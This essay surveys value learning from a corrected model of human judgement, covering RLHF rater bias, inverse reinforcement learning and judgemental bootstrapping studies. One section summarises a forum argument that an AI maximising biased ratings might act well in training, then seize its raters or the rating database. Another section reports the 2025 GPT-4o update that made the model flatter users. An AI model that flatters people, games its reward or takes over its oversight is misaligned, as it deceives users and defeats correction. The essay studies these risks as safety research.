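# Learning human values from a corrected model of human judgement

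## The proposal and its terms

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI learn from data what people care about, so that programmers don't have to specify its goals by hand. The forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the usual reason for trying this. People are unlikely to arrive at a good specification of what an AI should do just by thinking hard, because even small errors can have bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses when it has suitable data. The obvious data are people's choices and judgements. But people make mistakes, often systematic ones, so a system that learns their judgements exactly will learn the mistakes too.

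One response is to model the act of judging. Designers write an *evaluation model*, a formal description of how a person gets from a situation to a judgement of how good it is. They remove the faults in human judgement that they know about, then use people's actual ratings to settle whatever the description leaves open. A short statement of this idea appears in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum for rationality and AI.

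### The exchange on LessWrong

The thread is in the comments on Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which attacks scenarios where an AI meant to be friendly does something monstrous. In one, from the writer Gary Marcus, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a neural network learns from a large set of images labelled "happiness" or "not happiness". It ends up classifying tiny molecular smiley faces as happiness, and the AI tiles the galaxy with them. Loosemore finds these stories incoherent because a machine intelligent enough to carry them out would also be intelligent enough to notice that people object, and its designers could add code that checks its plans against their intentions. Part of the discussion turned to the more constructive question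 of how a machine could get a concept like "good" right to begin with.

One suggestion was to have people label a list of examples and then search for the simplest concept that agrees with their labels in, say, 90% of cases. "Simplest" here means lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the concept. The thread also includes the objection that a plain classifier, a program that learns from such labels how to sort new cases, would just learn human judgements. If the system is ever to disagree with a person, its designers need some standard besides simplicity and agreement with what people said. Allowing 10% disagreement does little to help. A search for simple concepts discards labels that fit no pattern, but it tends to keep mistakes that people make consistently, because those form a pattern too, often a simple one.

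The commenter made the proposal a little later in the same exchange, in one sentence with three parts. The AI's goal system, the component that ranks outcomes, should be a "debugged" model of human evaluative processes, by which the commenter meant one "cured of systematic faults". Actual human evaluations should then train the model's free parameters. Learning feedback should also run from the AI's learned concept of "human" to those parameters. The commenter wanted the AI to form its conceptual map of the world before anyone gave it goals or the ability to act.

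The respondent called this a good idea but said that somebody still has to supply a "skeleton" of a normative human model, one whose parts can be filled in from data and which will infer the right goals after enough training. The respondent also had some doubt about whether a machine's learned concepts would match human ones. The proposer agreed with the earlier objection that a system able to disagree with people needs some further standard, and suggested using how accurate the system's predictions are when someone deliberately changes the conditions.

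The proposal is only a few sentences long, with no equations, no experiment and no list of the faults in human judgement to correct. Its substance comes from research under other names, mainly inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect agents and the study of bias in human feedback.

### Judgement as a formula

The skeleton is easier to discuss in symbols. A general form for it is

judgement = f(situation; value parameters, error parameters) + noise

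Here f is the evaluation model. A *free parameter* is a number in f that the designers estimate from data. The value parameters are the free parameters that represent what the person cares about. The error parameters represent how the person's judgement departs from those values. *Noise* is random variation that averages out over many ratings, while a *systematic error* recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so averaging more ratings does not remove it.

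A teacher marking essays shows the difference. Suppose she means to mark only the argument. If she marks one essay on several evenings, it might get 12, then 13, then 11, depending on her mood and on what she read just before. This variation is noise, and the average of many markings settles near the mark she thinks the essay deserves. Suppose also that she unknowingly adds a mark and a half for neat handwriting. The average of a thousand markings still contains that mark and a half. A second teacher will help only if he doesn't share her bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analysis of the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, makes the same distinction for machine learning. It says that neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels with only a moderate loss of performance, but that standard training does not remove systematic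 error, which raters who work under the same conditions may all share.

For the teacher, the formula becomes

mark = v × (quality of the argument) + e × (neatness) + noise

where neatness is 1 for a neat essay and 0 for an untidy one. Given enough essays of every kind, including neat weak ones and untidy strong ones, the fit will find v close to 1 and e close to 1.5. To correct the model, the designers keep the fitted v and reset e to the value it would have in a judge without the fault, here zero. The result is the *corrected model*. A neat essay with an argument worth 14 gets 15.5 from the teacher and 14 from the corrected model, and the two will disagree in this way about every neat essay. This is the disagreement that a plain classifier could never reach, because the classifier's only standard is the teacher's own mark.

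The error parameters have to be in the model during the fit and come out afterwards. This order matters more than the wording in the thread suggests. If designers took "debugged" literally, they would remove the neatness term first and then fit the rest of the model to the teacher's real marks, which still contain the neatness bonus. If the strong essays in her pile are mostly neat, an untidy essay with an argument worth 10 might get 10, and a neat one with an argument worth 14 might get 15.5. Four points of argument would then appear to earn 5.5 marks, so a fit to this difference would attribute the bonus to the argument and put the value parameter v at about 1.4 when it should be 1.

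Another forum essay, *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, starts from an ideal optimiser, a procedure that always finds the best action for a given utility function (a function that scores each outcome by how desirable it is). The designers handicap the optimiser with every human weakness known from psychology, including limited search, poor use of evidence and a long list of biases. They then look for the utility function that best explains human behaviour when the handicapped optimiser pursues it, and give that function to an AI without the handicaps. The essay acknowledges that a bias the designers miss goes into the utility function, and that they may never get it out. In the teacher's case, this would happen if nobody thought of handwriting.

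### A worked model from the research literature

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) comes closest to a full instance of the formula, and it predates most current work on the subject. It describes a person by a utility function, a set of beliefs that may be false, a discount rate k, a noise level, and a type that specifies whether the person discounts the future and, if so, whether he foresees how this will affect his later choices. The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward at delay d is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and delays in days, he prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to him now. If both are delayed by another thirty days, he prefers the $110, which is now worth about $3.44 to him, while the $100 is worth about $3.23. So he plans to wait for the larger sum, but when the thirtieth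 day comes he takes the smaller one.

In the general formula, the utility function holds the value parameters, and the false beliefs and discounting are errors, but the model's output is a choice rather than a rating. Evans and colleagues estimate everything together by Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible persons and gives more weight to those who would probably have made the recorded choices. In one example, an agent walks through a small grid of streets on three occasions and eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference is for donuts, and one of the three outings has to be treated as noise. The fuller model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe and sometimes gives in to temptation on the way. This result, based on three invented outings, only slightly favours that explanation,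 but the probability rises when the researchers assume beforehand that large random slips are less likely. The two models give opposite explanations of the same behaviour, and they differ only in their error parameters.

### What the data cannot decide

The teacher's case depended on the assumption that she means to mark only the argument. Suppose instead that she thinks neat work is a courtesy to the reader and deserves a mark and a half. Her marks and the fit stay the same, but the 1.5 is now one of her values and nobody should reset it. A *normative assumption* is a premise like this about what counts as an error or a value, which cannot be inferred from observing behaviour alone.

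The term comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that there is no unique way to split a person's behaviour into what the person wants and how the person plans to get it. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish the true split from others that would lead to much worse results. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either. So the word "normative" in the thread's phrase about a skeleton matters a good deal. Whoever builds the skeleton has to decide which of its parameters are errors, because no number of ratings can determine this.

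### Two neighbouring methods

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, a number for each thing it does in each situation, and learns by trial and error to get a high total. The inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert demonstrates routes through a city. A program could copy the turns, or it could look for the reward function (favouring short journeys or quiet streets, for example) that best accounts for the routes, and then apply it to streets the expert never drove. Economists use a closely related method called discrete choice modelling, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two together. Both works call the problem ill-posed, because many reward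 functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any route, because it makes all routes equally good.

The proposal differs from standard inverse reinforcement learning in its data and its treatment of mistakes. It relies mainly on explicit evaluations rather than actions. Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes, as Evans and colleagues point out, that people choose the best option apart from random slips. In their example, someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, and a model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. This matters most to designers who want an AI to do better than people. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, much work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, which can at best match human performance. One commenter on that essay argues that an AI needs a good model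 of human mistakes to go further. The commenters call this a "mistake model", and it plays the same role as the error parameters in the proposal.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences and gives each output a score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score highly. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

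P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With this equation, a lasting bias in the raters becomes part of the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time because they like confident wording. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores that answer about 0.4 higher, and the chatbot learns to sound confident. More comparisons would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not remove the bias.

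RLHF and the proposal thus use much the same data but fit different models to it. A reward model has many free parameters, but none of them represents values separately from errors, so its designers have no separate error parameters to reset. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews attempts to add this structure. Some fit a single number for how rational people's feedback is. Others learn the procedures people use to decide, and these often work better with known biases built in. The paper criticizes the earlier methods for adjusting for the situation as a whole. If a question tends to provoke a bias, they discount every response to it, including the responses that avoided the bias.

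### The order of the steps

With the terms in place, the proposal comes out as a sequence:

1. Designers decide whether to correct people's ratings at all, since they could also learn the ratings as given.
2. They choose the form of f, the thread's "skeleton".
3. They state their normative assumptions: which parameters count as errors, and what value each would have in a judge without the fault.
4. They collect ratings and estimate the value parameters and the error parameters together.
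5. They reset the error parameters and test the corrected model, preferably on cases unlike those that supplied the ratings.
6. They connect the model to the AI's learned concept of a human, the representation it has formed from its general data of what people are and how they think.

The AI may well have formed that concept before the other steps begin, as the commenter on LessWrong wanted. Connecting the concept to the model still comes last, because there are no parameters for it to inform until the model has been fitted.

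## Whether to correct human ratings or learn them as given

Designers could skip most of the proposal and train an AI on the ratings as they stand, which is roughly what companies do with RLHF. Correcting the ratings first requires a theory of human error, and a bad theory could spoil good ratings. The extra work is worth it only if the errors do real harm once a machine has learned them and designers can describe them well enough to remove them.

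### Yudkowsky's claim about biased raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came up with the smiley-face example, thinks the raters would die if an AI learned their ratings as given and then maximised them perfectly. People who rate an AI's behaviour make errors that are regular and easy to describe, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. A system that learns to predict the ratings accurately therefore learns a wrong description of what the raters want. In his view, this problem comes from the environment and not the learning system, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

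In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a sceptic and a defender debate this claim. One commenter gives an example of such an error. The commenter says that most people, if asked how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia, will answer that no amount is too much. The right amount can't be infinite, because the same money could save other children. People give this answer because it sounds good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. An AI that took the answer literally would spend everything on the first sick child it found.

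The sceptic accepts that a reward model trained on such answers will be wrong in places and that people will lose something there, but asks why a model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be a catastrophe. The defender replies that small errors are harmless as long as they stay small in every situation the AI might bring about, and he thinks they don't. He considers "bias" a misleading word for human ratings because it suggests that they are nearly right, when in many situations they are far from what people want.

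The teacher from the previous section shows how an error can be small in the data and large elsewhere. Her handwriting bonus never exceeds 1.5 marks on real essays, because their neatness runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a machine writes essays to get high marks from her. It has ten hours, and each hour adds either one point of argument or one unit of neatness. The machine's neatness has no upper limit, and the bonus keeps growing with it. An hour on the argument earns 1 mark and an hour on handwriting earns 1.5, so the machine spends all ten hours on handwriting and gets 15 marks for an essay with no argument.

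The sceptic next suggests that if an AI saw a trillion situations that he would call happy, the examples might settle every aspect of happiness that matters to him, even though his own concept is fuzzy. The defender agrees that the AI would probably form a concept of happiness much like ours, even without labels, but says it could have that concept without pursuing happiness. Its reward in training comes from the ratings. Where high ratings and people's happiness differ, an AI that pursues high ratings gets more reward than one that pursues happiness, so training favours the pursuit of ratings. A powerful AI of this kind might later lock its raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the rating software and fill the database with approvals.

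The sceptic objects that raters would punish anything of the sort during training. The defender answers that an AI with a good model of its own training would avoid it in a simulation, because the real raters outside would mark it down. The same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters once it could reach them. By the end the sceptic finds the argument plausible but is wary of any purely analytical argument about superintelligent systems. This caution seems fair, because the dialogue contains no experiments and the argument depends on the AI choosing its actions by searching for whatever best serves an internal goal. The sceptic suspects that GPT-4, for example, is closer to a collection of overlapping habits. The defender also grants that Yudkowsky's claim covers only what happens if an AI maximises ratings, and that whether training on labelled examples produces such an AI is a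 separate question.

Commenters on the dialogue also disagree about whether maximising a flawed rating necessarily leads to bad outcomes. One commenter, who has proved theorems about this with a colleague, models the rating as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. The commenter says that selecting for ever higher U can still give unlimited V, for example when V has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme values of V are more common than equally extreme values of X. In the essay example, the machine could raise X more easily than V, so it raised only X. Another commenter doubts that real errors look like a separate term added to the true value, and the first concedes that the result has a serious weakness because it assumes V and X are independent.

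The most useful point in the dialogue for the proposal is one both participants accept: raters who knew everything would largely remove the problem, because their ratings would always match people's happiness during training. A corrected model tries to produce the same match by correcting for raters' errors, which would take away the AI's incentive to prefer ratings to happiness. But as the defender points out, if the two always agree in training, then training doesn't determine which one the AI ends up pursuing, and they may diverge later.

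### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much milder version of the problem has already affected the public. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback.

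OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

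Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it, but the test relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem, so the test could hardly have detected it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

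The case is good evidence that a bias in ratings can get into a widely used product and past its tests, but it provides little evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent information, and reports no experiment that isolates the thumbs-up signal. It describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also made a judgement when it called the users' approval an error. Some people who gave a thumbs-up to flattery may have wanted to be flattered, but OpenAI's published model specification discourages sycophancy.

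### Christiano's argument from mimicry

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues for correcting human ratings even if learning them as given wouldn't cause a disaster. In machine learning, a more accurate model is normally a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate that person, including their mistakes. This is fine if the aim is to do a task as well as an expert. Many important uses of AI, however, will need better decisions than any available expert can make.

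The AI can therefore improve on the person only through its model of the person's mistakes. This error model specifies which parts of the person's behaviour the AI should discard and, by implication, which it should keep, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". In the teacher's case, the improvement comes entirely from somebody's decision to classify e as an error.

### Models that beat their judges

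This seems to contradict what psychologists had found decades earlier, that a model of an expert judge built only from the judge's own judgements was often more accurate than the judge. Building such a model is called *judgemental bootstrapping*.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using the patients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all already had a clear diagnosis. Each psychologist rated every patient's profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then ran a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 MMPI scores. The resulting 11 weights, one for each score, were the model of that psychologist. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses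 to fit the model, only to check afterwards whether the psychologist or the model had been more accurate.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
| Model of that average rating | .33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Best linear weights, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | .46 |

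The model was more accurate than the psychologist whose judgements it was fitted to in 25 of the 29 cases. The advantage was small, but it persisted when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the other nine-tenths. The models were more accurate in 72% of those comparisons.

His explanation is that people have off days, which add noise to their ratings and only make them less accurate. The regression keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and applies it identically every time. This also removes the apparent conflict with Christiano, because the model does better than the psychologist by being an imperfect copy that leaves out the noise from off days.

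### Noise and systematic error in Goldberg's figures

The study also shows how much error this method leaves in place. Goldberg used an equation, known as the lens model equation, that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

accuracy of the model = G × R_e

R_e is the accuracy of the best linear weights, .46 here. R_s measures how closely a linear model can predict the judge's ratings, and for the typical psychologist it was .77. G is the correlation between the predictions of the model of the judge and those of the best weights, .68 here. The last term covers any valid insight that a linear model misses, and C was only .08. Replacing the judge with the model sets R_s to 1, because the model is perfectly consistent, and this removes the last term. The model's accuracy is then .68 × .46, or about .31.

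This procedure doesn't change G. If a psychologist consistently gives too much weight to one MMPI score, so does the model, and G stays below 1. If G were 1, the model would reach .46. On these averages, bootstrapping gains about .03 by removing noise, and removing the faulty weights would gain another .15. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helps only a little. G for the average rating was .72, which suggests that they shared most of their faulty weighting. Goldberg quotes a warning from an earlier book on personnel testing that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

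Later reviews have mostly confirmed the gain from consistency, though its size varies a lot. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of forecasting studies in fields from education to finance, found that the models were more accurate than unaided experts in eight of eleven comparisons and less accurate in one. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks. The models did better in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, and the interval for experts includes zero. When they corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain was .23. They also note that a larger meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), which covers 249 task environments from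 86 papers, found that success differed widely between tasks.

One of their comparisons is especially relevant to ratings of value. Most of the tasks had an objective answer, such as the next day's temperature or whether a company went bankrupt, but in four tasks the standard was another person's judgement. The average gain in those four was .03, with an interval from −.19 to .25, so they provide no real evidence either way.

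Surprisingly, the weights may not even have to come from the judge. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' hiring judgements with formulas that used randomly chosen weights. In three datasets with 847 people in total, random weights reliably beat the experts as long as they were applied consistently.

Suppose employers have two test scores for each applicant, where higher is better on both, and the scores have equal spread and a correlation of .5. Weighting the scores 9 to 1 produces totals that correlate at about .91 with the totals from equal weights. Any sensible-looking weights give nearly the same ranking, so a formula differs from a person mainly in applying its weights consistently.

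A model can therefore outperform a judge without capturing what the judge knows, let alone what the judge cares about. The success of bootstrapping does not show that the proposal's value parameters are right, because even random weights can outperform a judge. An AI that searches for extreme outcomes, like the machine that spent ten hours on handwriting, would also go beyond the ordinary cases where different weights give similar rankings.

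### The difficulty of describing error

Goldberg could find the best weights because he had the correct diagnoses. Designers who want to correct people's judgements of value have no right answers to compare them with, so they need another basis for modelling people's errors. According to Christiano's first argument, this error model is essential, but he also argues that nobody knows how to write one.

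Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. We are given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This removes all the practical obstacles, since we don't need to predict the person's behavior or collect more data, but Christiano still considers the problem wide open.

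Most error models in inverse reinforcement learning allow for little more than random mistakes in a person's choices or noise in the observations of them. But people's decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. If there is a principled answer to what the brain as a whole optimises, it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone wants. Christiano therefore doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. For example, to predict which consequences a person will fail to consider, a model has to include how that person considers things, which is a large part of how they think.

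Machine learning can't fill the gap in the usual way either. It usually judges models by predictive accuracy, but two models can predict a person's behaviour equally well and classify different parts of it as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a precise version of this point.

Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, it is approximately right to treat them as rational with a simple pattern of error. He doubts this would work for designing a city or running a company.

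The argument is strongest against a complete error model. Designers could instead correct only a few errors that they have independent reasons to believe in. The teacher would probably agree, if shown the pattern in her marks, that handwriting shouldn't count. This approach is reasonable, but correcting one error can make the ratings less accurate if that error was offsetting another. Suppose she adds 1.5 marks for neat handwriting and, without noticing, takes 1 mark off long essays because they tire her. A long, neat essay gets half a mark too much. If the designers remove only the neatness bonus, it gets a full mark too little.

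### Better conditions for rating

Designers who doubt that they can describe human error could try to collect ratings with fewer errors. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues for studying how to do this through experiments with people. It lists several reasons why direct questions get poor answers. People tend to answer them with quick intuitive judgements, which are open to bias. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, such as the medicine and law needed to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thought than a person can give them. The ideal answer is the one people would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. The approach appeals to designers because the raters correct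 their own errors.

A simple step in this direction is to ask raters which of two options they prefer in light of a particular argument, instead of just which they prefer. A more ambitious method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In the paper's example, someone is deciding between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. One system objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person can follow this exchange and judge it even if they knew nothing about passport services beforehand.

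Debate between AI systems helps most when raters lack knowledge, and it could backfire when they are biased. A judge who likes having their prejudices confirmed will reward the system that confirms them, so a system trained to win will learn to do that. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may improve the conclusions of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of judges below it. The paper presents this threshold as an intuition that still needs testing. It proposes experiments in which people take the place of the AI debaters, so that researchers can study how people judge debates before AI systems can debate well enough.

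Goldberg's study provides some older evidence for improving the ratings. The average of all 29 psychologists' judgements correlated .35 with the diagnosis, compared with .31 for the typical model, and modelling that average didn't improve it. But this approach needs 29 people to judge every case and, like bootstrapping, doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Training may also help. The models in Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis gained less over experts than over novices, as one would expect if experts made fewer of the errors that a model removes, although Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

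OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode was largely of this kind. The company said it would change how it collects feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also decided to take its hands-on testers' opinions more seriously. These testers had spent far longer with the model than a user who rates a single reply, and they were the ones who noticed that something was wrong. But they couldn't say exactly what it was, and some were more worried about a change in tone.

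Better rating conditions can't remove every error. Some biases survive long reflection, and a rater who sees only part of what an AI did can't judge the rest, however much time they have. The approach also relies on a simple error model, because whoever chooses the conditions assumes that people make fewer mistakes under them. This assumption is easy to accept when raters are well rested, but harder to accept when they have just spent an hour listening to a persuasive AI.

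The two approaches work well together, since a corrected model still has to learn from ratings, and better ratings contain less error for it to model. Designers could also collect hurried and careful ratings of the same cases and compare them to estimate how hurry affects people's judgement. The careful ratings would then take the place of Goldberg's diagnoses, but only for errors that people avoid by taking more care.

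## Choosing the form of the evaluation model

Designers need a specific f to correct ratings. The teacher's f had one term for the argument and one for the neatness. The formula for real raters is unknown, so designers have to borrow one from psychology, economics or computer science, where researchers have built models of judgement for other purposes. These models range from one equation with a single error parameter to neural networks with billions of parameters, none of which represents an error.

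### Noisy rationality

The simplest model assumes that people know what they want and usually choose it, apart from random slips that become rarer as they become more costly. The *Boltzmann choice rule* puts this into an equation:

P(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / Σ e^(β × U(b))

The sum runs over every available option b. U is the person's utility function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. With only two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, with β × U as the score.

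Suppose the teacher compares an essay worth 14 with one worth 12, and her β is 0.5. Multiplying the 2-mark difference by 0.5 gives 1, so she picks the better essay with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the essays were 6 marks apart, the probability would be about 0.95.

Designers who use this model fix the shape of the rule and estimate U and β. The model allows only for random errors, so correcting it means making β very large. Anything the person does consistently goes into U, including the teacher's bonus for neatness.

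*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. Psychologists call this underestimate the planning fallacy. Noisy rationality gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

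The Boltzmann model still has defenders, and Rohin Shah became one. In December 2020 he discussed his paper on a podcast with the researcher Daniel Filan, who suggested that if people are biased in many strange ways, it might be best to assume as little as possible about them. Shah mostly agreed. A usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both without a theory of any particular bias. But he thought it would need more data than a model with the right biases, and would probably settle on the wrong values wherever people err systematically. To keep the right values, it would have to attribute a repeated mistake to chance every time the person made it.

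### Named biases

Designers who know about a particular bias can write it into the model. Evans and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule for each single choice and add false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the calculation of what each option is worth. Their model also distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, which they illustrate with two walkers who have the same discount rate and both prefer a vegetarian cafe to donuts. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut shop, and when she gets close she gives in and eats there. Beth foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route. Alice is a *naive* discounter, who plans as if her later self will weigh the options as she does now, while Beth is a *sophisticated* one, who correctly predicts her later choices.

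To infer preferences, biases and beliefs together, the program treats each combination of settings as a candidate person. It calculates the probability that each candidate would take the observed walk, then multiplies this by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. Suppose there are two candidates for Alice, equally plausible at the start. One prefers donuts and would take her route 5% of the time, because another branch of the donut shop is closer to her starting point. The other prefers the cafe, discounts naively, and would take her route 40% of the time. After the walk, the second candidate has a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Evans and colleagues do the same calculation over a grid of many candidates.

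The estimates constrain one another. If Alice is a naive discounter, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. The estimates also depend on beliefs. If Beth's longer route leads past a closed noodle shop that she thought was open, she may simply have wanted noodles, and her detour is only weak evidence about temptation. The program keeps both explanations and weights them by how likely she was to have the false belief.

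The walkers are invented and have no true preferences to check these inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the restaurants and had gone to the cafe on two earlier occasions. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. For each route, the model and the people had the same top three explanations, and both rated false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency. In the third, 50 people saw the three outings on which the walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, close to the model's probability of 0.59, but the margin of error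 was 7 points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges shows only that the model explains behaviour as people do. If people commonly misread one another, a model that matches them will make the same mistakes, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds more everyday errors. At each step, the simulated agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer". It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can forget its keys and lock itself out of the house. It also sometimes does something it didn't intend.

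In one test, an agent in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. Both human observers and the model inferred the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that point, a Boltzmann model assigned less probability to the red gem and more to a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Over 16 such episodes, the model's inferences had a correlation of .87 with the average inferences of 18 people. The model did slightly worse than the simpler models on episodes where the agent had only made a wrong move, but much better where the agent had planned badly.

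In all these models, designers fix a list of errors and a formula for each, and the data determine how strong each error is and what the person values. Modelling the wrong bias can be worse than modelling none. For example, a program that attributed the student's lateness to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

### Models of the act of rating

The proposal relies mainly on ratings, but the models so far produce choices. A rating involves extra steps, because the rater must work out how much something is worth to her and then express this on a bounded scale. One account from neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain makes economic decisions, treats the first step as a kind of perception.

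The brain can represent values only with limited precision. According to this account, it makes fine distinctions among values it encounters often and coarse ones among rare values, which is known as *efficient coding*. When the rater needs a judgement, her brain combines the noisy internal signal with its expectations about how good things usually are. This is *Bayesian decoding*. In symbols, an item with true value v produces the signal

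r = F(v) + noise

where the noise has standard deviation σ and F rises most steeply where values are most common, so that two common values close together still produce clearly different signals. The brain decodes r into an estimate of v, and the rater translates the estimate into a position on the scale. If σ is small, the average estimate before this translation is approximately

average estimate = v + c(v) × σ²

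Here c(v) depends on how the frequency of values changes around v. It is positive just above the most common value and negative just below it, so estimates drift away from the most common value.

Decoding complicates the distinction between noise and systematic error, because it turns part of the random noise in the signal into a bias that averaging more ratings won't remove. This bias grows with the square of the noise, so halving a rater's internal noise cuts the bias to a quarter.

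Neuroeconomists tested the account by asking 38 volunteers how much they would like to eat each of 64 Swiss supermarket products, then unexpectedly asking them to rate all the products again. The volunteers then chose between pairs of the products, knowing they would have to eat one of their choices. They chose less consistently between products whose ratings had varied more from one round to the next. The model fitted the ratings better than an alternative with equal noise all along the scale. It also predicted the choices better than the competing models did, even though its values and expectations came from the ratings and only its noise levels were fitted to the choices. Results were similar in a second group of 37 people, who used a numbered scale instead of a plain line.

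The most useful experiment for the proposal put raters under time pressure. Twenty-four people saw each product once for 0.9 seconds and once for 2.6 seconds. In the shorter viewing, ratings shifted away from the most common value for products near that value, and towards it for products farther away. Added noise alone would have left the average ratings unchanged. The model had predicted the shifts, including the reversal, which appears once the estimates have to fit on a scale with fixed ends.

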